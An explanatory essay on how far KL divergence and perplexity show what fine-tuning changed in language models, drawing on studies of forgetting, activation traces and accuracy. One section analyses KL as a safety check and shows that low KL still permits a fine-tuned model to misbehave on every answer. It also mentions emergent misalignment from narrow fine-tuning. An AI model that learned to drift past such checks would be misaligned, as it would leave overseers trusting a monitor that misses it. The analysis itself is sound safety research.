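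With a KL penalty on prompts from the new task, one benchmark still fell by 36%. Kumar and colleagues then applied a penalty to random token sequences, which have no connection to any ability. Across three subjects and three model sizes, the worst loss on any benchmark was 9.1%. The two penalties also measure change differently. The second compares the average numerical representations of the predicted tokens, so a shift to a near-synonym adds little to the penalty, whereas KL treats all tokens as unrelated. In tests on one subject, with both measures applied to the same real examples, this one protected the worst-affected benchmarks better than KL did.

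Real examples protected mainly the abilities they covered. On six further benchmarks, a curated set of images and text preserved the ability to read text in images, which the set covered, but allowed a loss of 29.9% elsewhere. The worst loss with random tokens was 7.4%. These results show that a penalty for drifting on the new task can leave individual abilities unprotected. Because they concern penalties during training, they do not show that KL on random text would be a good measure of drift. Forgetting was much milder in the four text-only models that Kumar and colleagues tested.

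How much RL makes a model forget also depends on what the model knew beforehand. Kumar and colleagues also trained a small network on the clothing and digit tasks, but theirs had learned only the clothing task before RL began. RL on the digits cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. In the original experiment, the base model had already learned both tasks, so RL could build on correct answers the model already gave. RL's reputation for stability may come partly from experiments in which the base model could already do the new task to some extent.

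The evidence supports different claims for different texts:

| Text used for KL | What a low KL supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers from the new task | The model has probably forgotten less on average than models with a much higher KL that started from the same base and learned the same task. | Whether any particular ability is intact. |
| Old tasks | The model's predictions on those tasks have changed little. | Whether other tasks have suffered. A high KL also does not show that the answers got worse. |
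| General text, such as web pages | The model continues ordinary text much as before. | Whether it still follows instructions, uses tools and refuses harmful requests as before. |

Researchers still need to test a particular ability before claiming that a model has kept it. If they run several tests, they should report the largest drop in score as well as the average change, because gains on other tests can offset that drop in the average.

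### Staying close to a trusted model

The same reasoning appears in safety arguments. If developers know from long use that a base model behaves well, a fine-tuned version that stays close to it should behave well too. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong post, tentatively makes this argument after reviewing the objectives used in RL. These methods mostly shift probability from a model's worse actions to its better ones. Some also limit the size of each update, and GRPO was introduced with a KL penalty. According to the post, this trend should reduce failures in which "the model does something extremely unexpected which leads to high anticipated reward". An action the model never tries during training cannot earn a reward, so RL of this kind cannot directly reinforce it.

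KL can put a limit on misbehaviour. Divide all possible answers to a prompt into those that contain some misbehaviour and those that do not. The KL over whole answers can't be smaller than the KL between the total probabilities of the two groups. If the base model misbehaves in one answer in a million, the highest possible rates after fine-tuning are as follows:

| KL over the whole answer (nats) | Highest rate, if this is the reverse KL | Highest rate, if this is the forward KL |
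|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 13.8 | 100% | over 99.99% |

Reverse KL gives the tighter limit, but both limits are loose for answers of ordinary length. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, a fine-tuned model could misbehave every time with a total KL of 13.8 nats, or a mean of 0.0138 nats per token. That mean is less than half the KL that llama.cpp's developers measured for a common 4-bit version of Llama 3.

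The table describes the worst case, and most changes of that size have nothing to do with misbehaviour. But anyone who relies on KL alone for a safety guarantee has to allow for the worst case. Averaging KL over many prompts gives even weaker protection, because a behaviour that appears only on rare prompts barely changes the average.

The argument also depends on the base model being as good as its developers believe. Kumar and colleagues note that their own method preserves the base model's behaviour whether or not that behaviour was safe.

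### Small weight changes with wide effects

Developers also try to keep models stable by limiting how far the weights move, for example with a low learning rate. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves that this may not be enough. Training on a few examples moves the weights in directions that change the outputs on those examples. If the same directions also change the outputs on other inputs, the model cannot fit the examples without changing those outputs too. For instance, if a weight is multiplied by 1,000 in calculating two different outputs, moving it by 0.001 shifts both outputs by 1.

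Their theorem gives a minimum for the unintended change:

average squared change on other inputs ≥ constant × overlap² × average squared change on the training examples

The overlap measures how strongly the directions used in training affect the other inputs. The constant depends on properties of the network, and the theorem assumes a squared-error loss and small weight changes. The limit weakens as the number of training examples grows.

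Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, two-layer networks and a small model with one attention layer. In the attention model, penalizing weight changes made them much smaller, but outputs on other inputs still changed substantially when the overlap was high. Similarity to the training examples did not reliably predict the size of the output change, which in some tests was larger on inputs further from those examples. The researchers suggest that overlap might explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a language model behave badly on unrelated prompts, but did not run experiments on language models.

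The theorem concerns the distance between weights, so it doesn't show that predictions can change while KL stays low. KL measured on the affected inputs would reflect the change. But it is hard to know which inputs to measure, because neither small weight changes nor a comparison on the training task rules out changes on other inputs.

### Traces in internal activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning affects a language model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its prediction, even on unrelated text. They examined 33 models that had been narrowly fine-tuned to learn, for example, false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a liking for cats. They ran each model and its base on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between the two models'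 activations at each of the first five tokens.

Existing techniques can translate such a difference into words. For one model with false beliefs about baking, the top results included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers amplified the difference and added it to a model's activations as it wrote, its answers to unrelated requests resembled the training data. For instance, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a line about a "cozy cat coffee".

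To measure how much the traces reveal, the researchers asked an AI agent to identify the purpose of each model's training. With the traces and five prompts to the models, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of them. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the traces and for 1% without them.

The traces also affected the models' predictions. When the researchers replaced that part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, its predictions of the training text got worse. For two of the three models tested, predictions of ordinary text improved. KL on ordinary text should therefore reflect some of the effect, but a single number would not identify the change as being about baking or cats. Minder and colleagues did not report KL, so their results do not show whether a model can have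 both a strong trace and a low KL. They also do not show that a trace on ordinary text leads to harmful behaviour there.

Broad training to produce a chat assistant left little or no readable trace, so the finding applies mainly to narrow fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary text into the specialised training data greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent on average identified no more than the general topic of the training, but in some cases the models also learned the intended false facts less well. Minder and colleagues caution that other side effects of narrow training may remain after the readable trace has gone.

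## Divergence and perplexity as evidence of accuracy

A fine-tuned model that stays close to its base model keeps the base model's mistakes along with its abilities, so low divergence doesn't show that its answers are correct. Perplexity is, in practice, only loosely related to accuracy. A model that knows an answer should give it a high probability, but perplexity depends on how much probability the model gives to one particular wording, while accuracy usually depends on which answer it ranks first.

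### Learning invented facts

In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) compared cross-entropy (CE) with accuracy throughout a fine-tuning run. They invented 120 facts about fictional places and other entities and phrased each as 30 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for training and 10 for testing. The 1,200 test questions tested facts from the training data in new wording. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 12 epochs, or passes through the training data. After each epoch, they measured the cross-entropy of the correct answers and how often the model's own answers contained the correct one.

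At first, cross-entropy and failures fell together. Between epochs 5 and 12, mean cross-entropy rose by 60%, while the failure rate rose by only about 3 percentage points, from 12.4% to 15.2% with greedy decoding and from 15.0% to 17.6% with sampling. The 60% figure exaggerates the contrast, since it corresponds to a 14% rise in perplexity, from 1.24 to 1.41. Still, over the 12 epochs, mean cross-entropy had a correlation of only 0.27 with failures under greedy decoding, compared with 0.84 for median cross-entropy.

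A small group of badly predicted tokens can produce this pattern. Suppose that 95% of answer tokens have almost no surprisal and that the model gives each of the others a probability of 1.4%. The mean surprisal is 0.05 × 4.27 = 0.21 nats. If further training cuts that probability to 0.1%, the mean rises to 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.35 nats, while the median stays near zero. Greedy decoding would already have chosen a different token at those positions, so the number of wrong answers need not change.

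In the real run, the 95th percentile of token losses rose by 47% while the median fell. Most of the 20 test questions with the highest losses were fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____". The model put a question mark where "Skyhold" belonged, although it answered questions about the same facts correctly when they were phrased differently. Much of the extreme loss therefore came from the format of the questions.

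Loss also rose on questions that the model answered correctly, from 0.208 nats at epoch 5 to 0.322 at epoch 12. One possible reason is that the accuracy test counts a correct answer even if it follows a few introductory words, while the cross-entropy calculation uses the probability that the model gives the answer immediately.

The median has a serious weakness of its own, as an appendix to the study shows:

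| | Epoch 4 | Epoch 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy (nats) | 0.216 | 0.346 |
| Median cross-entropy (nats) | 0.00094 | 0.00010 |
| 95th percentile (nats) | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Accuracy, greedy decoding | 87.7% | 84.8% |

Epoch 4 had the highest accuracy of the 12 epochs. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest mean or the lowest 95th percentile would have selected it, but choosing the lowest median would have selected epoch 12. The median's high correlation with failures probably comes mostly from the first few epochs, when both were falling quickly. After that, the median kept falling while failures rose. This later decline reflects only a rise in the probability of a typical answer token from 99.91% to 99.99%, which hardly affects the answers. The mean rose with failures, though it exaggerated the late damage.

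### When the mean and the median agree

Guo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they could control the size of the tail. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used it as a teacher for students of the same size. One student learned from the teacher's full distributions. The others saw only its top 40, 15 or 5 tokens at each position, rescaled to add up to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated each model's continuations of 200 stories from 1 to 5:

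| Model | Mean cross-entropy | Median | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

A student trained on only the teacher's five likeliest tokens at each position learns to concentrate its probability on the likeliest words. That lowers the loss at most positions but raises it sharply wherever the story continues with a less common word. Students with lower median loss received higher ratings, even though their mean loss was higher. The top-5 student was rated above both the full-distribution student and the teacher, but only its lead over the full-distribution student was statistically significant.

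Across 15 checkpoints of these five models, the correlation with the ratings was −0.935 for the median and −0.217 for the mean. For 18 checkpoints of models trained in the ordinary way, with different sizes and learning rates, both correlations were about −0.98. The mean matched the ratings more closely in this second group because a larger or better-trained model tends to improve on common and rare tokens together. The mean and median therefore ranked 96% of pairs of ordinary checkpoints in the same order, compared with 51% of pairs in the distillation group and only 18% in the fact-learning run.

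The ratings measure the quality of stories, which have no correct answers. The stories were also sampled from only the top 40 tokens, which removed many of the unlikely tokens that the students predicted badly. A task that depends on rare names or exact numbers might favour the mean instead. Checking whether the two statistics agree takes little extra computation because both come from the same token losses. If they disagree, the choice between checkpoints depends on the task and requires testing.

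### Confidence and correctness

Confidence also breaks the link between perplexity and accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study a model that answers questions with two possible answers and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. If the model is right a fraction a of the time, then

log-perplexity = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

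A wrong answer costs far more when the model is confident, so a less accurate model can have the lower perplexity:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 | 2.01 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 | 1.74 |

A model with a confidence of 0.99 would need an accuracy of 89.3% to match the perplexity of the model in the first row. The most accurate model also has a higher perplexity than the first-row model, because it assigns too little probability to its correct answers. Fine-tuning can change confidence and accuracy separately, so a change in perplexity could come from either.

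Veličković and colleagues tested how often this matters by training a small model to detect whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints, so perplexity was a good guide to accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. The result comes from one small model on an artificial task, but it suggests that perplexity is more reliable for ranking checkpoints on questions like those in the training data than on unfamiliar ones.

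They also prove that a single mistake can barely change the average loss over a long answer. The proof concerns a model that copies strings of bits, and it assumes greedy decoding and a common class of model designs. If the model copies one very long string confidently, changing one bit of the input barely alters its predictions, so it writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. Suppose the answer has 1,000 bits and the model gives the correct value of that bit a probability of 0.001. The error adds only 6.9/1,000 = 0.007 nats to the mean. The arithmetic is the same for a long mathematical solution with one wrong digit.

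### KL on the first token of an answer

KL is calculated without correct answers, so any link between KL and accuracy depends on which questions the researchers ask. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* reports such a link for EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. The researchers fine-tuned five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions about places. Before fine-tuning, they had each base model try to complete every fact many times and sorted the facts by how often the model succeeded.

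Whichever group of facts the models trained on, accuracy peaked at only 240 training examples. With 1,920 examples, the results for Llama-3-8B depended heavily on what it already knew about the training facts:

| Base model's success rate on the training facts | Accuracy, average of five groups | Accuracy on little-known facts | Accuracy on best-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.5% | 16.1% | 83.5% |
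| Up to 25% | 52.7% | 40.1% | 84.2% |
| 25–50% | 57.5% | 36.6% | 90.7% |
| 50–75% | 55.2% | 27.2% | 91.7% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% | 24.3% | 93.2% |

Test facts are "little-known" if the base model's success rate on them was above zero but at most 25%, and "best-known" if it was above 75%.

The study then computed reverse KL on the first token of the answer for fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, using only the best-known test facts. KL fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose as it grew further. It rose most for models trained on facts that the base model knew poorly. Accuracy on the same questions fell as KL rose. The study reports a strong correlation but no coefficient. The amount of training data could have influenced both KL and accuracy.

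The choice of questions matters even more. When the base model is already right over 75% of the time, a large change in its predictions can spoil many more answers than it can fix. On little-known facts, most of the base model's answers are wrong, so accuracy can improve only if the predictions change. Training on such facts led to 40.1% accuracy on other little-known facts, compared with 24.3% after training on the best-known ones. The study did not measure KL in this comparison, but a model that had stayed very close to its base would have kept most of the wrong answers.

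A further experiment gives better evidence that some of the change was harmful. The researchers took a version of Llama-3-8B trained on 1,920 facts that the base model had never completed correctly, and reset the 20% of weights that had changed most. This undid over 90% of the total change in weights and raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%. Resetting 40% raised it to 55.4%. But resetting 40% of the weights in a model trained on better-known facts cut its accuracy from 57.7% to 6.9%, so moving the weights closer to the base model does not reliably help.

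The study's ten-token limit also affects the KL figures. Suppose the base model gives "the" a probability of 0.6, the correct city 0.3 and a wrong city 0.1. Fine-tuning lowers "the" to almost zero and raises the two cities to 0.75 and 0.25. If "the" drops out of the top ten, the rescaled KL is zero, whereas the reverse KL over all three tokens is ln 2.5 = 0.92 nats. Ignoring this change is reasonable for predicting accuracy, because the correct city is still three times as likely as the wrong one.

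But the same limit can hide a loss of knowledge if the correct city drops out of the top ten. Each fine-tuned model also has its own ten tokens, so the KL values for two models may cover different possible answers. And the first token sometimes doesn't identify the answer, since "New" could begin New York or New Delhi. Reporting the full KL next to the rescaled one would at least show how much of the change involved filler words.

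### Predicting results after fine-tuning

Developers choosing a model to fine-tune would like to know in advance which candidate will end up most accurate. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity could tell them. They made 50 variants of one model with a billion parameters by continuing its pretraining with different objectives and mixtures of text. They measured each variant's perplexity on general text, then fine-tuned it on commonsense questions, questions with supporting documents, and factual questions without documents. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they checked whether the variant with the lower perplexity also did better after fine-tuning:

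| Predictor | Commonsense | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy with five worked examples, documents supplied | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Perplexity's predictions were right less than half the time, and they got worse as the difference between two variants grew. An uninformative measure would be right about half the time, but here lower perplexity tended to go with worse results.

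The training objectives probably explain much of this. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures. Others were trained to fill in missing spans, which earlier research had found useful before fine-tuning. Ordinary perplexity would favour the first group even if the second learned more useful skills. Zeng and colleagues note that lower perplexity usually goes with better results across models of different sizes, so the result does not show that lower perplexity is bad in general. But perplexity is a poor guide for choosing between models of the same size that were trained in different ways. A direct test with a few examples was more reliable, although it was still wrong for roughly a quarter to a third of pairs.

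Developers of the largest models disagree about a similar use of perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should use it as a shared measure of progress, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that pretraining loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not measure what RL adds afterwards. In Kaplan's figures, as given in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 even scores lower than o3 (137 compared with 149) despite having a lower loss (0.876 compared with 0.902), according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

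These losses are from the models before RL. Perplexity measured again after RL would reflect the change in predictions, but it would still depend on how closely the test text resembled the model's new way of writing.

### Perplexity gaps as a marker of knowledge

The filter in *TuneShift-KD* compares the perplexities of the fine-tuned and base models' answers with a threshold of 1.5 to pick out prompts that draw on specialised knowledge. A third model then trains on the fine-tuned model's answers to those prompts. The researchers compared this rule with others on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. Here a small fine-tuned model, Gemma-2B, supplied the answers and the larger Gemma-7B learned from them:

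| Prompts used to train Gemma-7B | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| Low perplexity for the fine-tuned answer, high for the base answer | 44.8% | 51.2% |
| Low for both | 40.2% | 39.5% |
| High for both | 35.4% | 34.4% |
| All prompts | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The rule selects useful training examples, but it may not do so by finding specialised knowledge. After fine-tuning, Gemma-2B solved only 15% of GSM8K problems, far fewer than Gemma-7B could solve without further training. Gemma-7B is therefore unlikely to have learned much mathematics from the smaller model. It may instead have learned to write out its working in the expected format.

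The formula behind the method also makes no reference to correct answers. If each model samples an answer to the same prompt and the fine-tuned model scores both, the expected gap is

gap in log-perplexity = (entropy of base − entropy of fine-tuned) + forward KL

Suppose the base model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and fine-tuning raises one of them to 0.95. The entropy falls by 0.49 nats and the forward KL is 0.83 nats, so the expected gap is 1.32 nats whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

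The study's examples include such a mistake. One prompt asks how many muffins remain after someone bakes five trays, each with eight chocolate and four blueberry muffins, and gives away ten. The correct answer is 50, but the fine-tuned model answered 10 and the base model answered 40. The rule kept the fine-tuned model's wrong solution as training material because that model assigned a perplexity of 1.16 to its own answer and 3.05 to the base model's.

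In another example, the task is to write a function that lists the first n Fibonacci numbers. The study labels the fine-tuned model's code correct and the base model's incorrect. These labels are reversed, because the fine-tuned model's function returns a single number and the base model's returns the list. The two perplexities, 1.28 and 1.45, are also on the same side of the threshold, so the prompt should have been rejected under the stated rule, but the study reports keeping it.

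A few examples cannot show how common such errors are. To find out, the researchers could grade random samples of the kept and rejected answers and compare the share of correct answers in each group. If the shares were similar, the method would be selecting confident answers rather than correct ones.

Other studies give reasons to expect that a model's confidence will not always match its correctness. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examined models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training example. Compared with ordinarily fine-tuned models, they often wrote text with lower perplexity, but a smaller share of their factual claims was correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how sure they were of an answer. Instruction-tuned models were significantly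 worse calibrated than their base models, meaning that their stated confidence matched their success rate less closely. Stated confidence differs from token probability, but the result is a reason for caution about using a fine-tuned model to judge its own answers.

### Choosing what to test

KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions have moved from the base model's, whether they got better or worse. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a text, regardless of the text's quality. If a test text names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that learns this error will have lower perplexity on that text. Perplexity will also be higher for a model that gives the right answer in a different style from the text. Distinguishing a change in accuracy from a change in style requires a task with known answers.

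Perplexity becomes more informative when the text consists of verified answers. With greedy decoding, a model is certain to reproduce an answer if it gives every token in it a probability above one half. A wrong answer must therefore contain at least one token with a surprisal of ln 2 = 0.69 nats or more, which gives

share of wrong answers ≤ average total surprisal per answer / 0.69

The limit is loose. If all the answers in the fact-learning experiment had been one token long, the mean of 0.216 nats at epoch 4 would have ruled out a failure rate above 31%, but the actual rate was 12.3%. Longer answers make the limit even looser. A high loss does not set a minimum failure rate, because a model that phrases its answers differently can still be perfectly accurate.

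Comparing a correct text with an incorrect one removes some of the effect of style. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal tokens, and counts the model as right if the correct version has the lower perplexity. It then checks how much of the difference comes from those tokens, since the correct version could have lower perplexity for an irrelevant reason. Tests built from domain keywords apply a similar idea to a single word. All of these tests require a known correct answer.

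Even when the answers aren't known, KL and perplexity can narrow down which checkpoints to test. A sudden rise in KL on questions the base model answered well is a reason to test for lost knowledge, in line with the forgetting experiments. A rise in mean cross-entropy while the median falls is also a reason to do so. In the fact-learning run, mean cross-entropy was lowest at epoch 4 and median cross-entropy at epoch 12. Testing only those two checkpoints on the 1,200 questions would have identified the most accurate of the 12.
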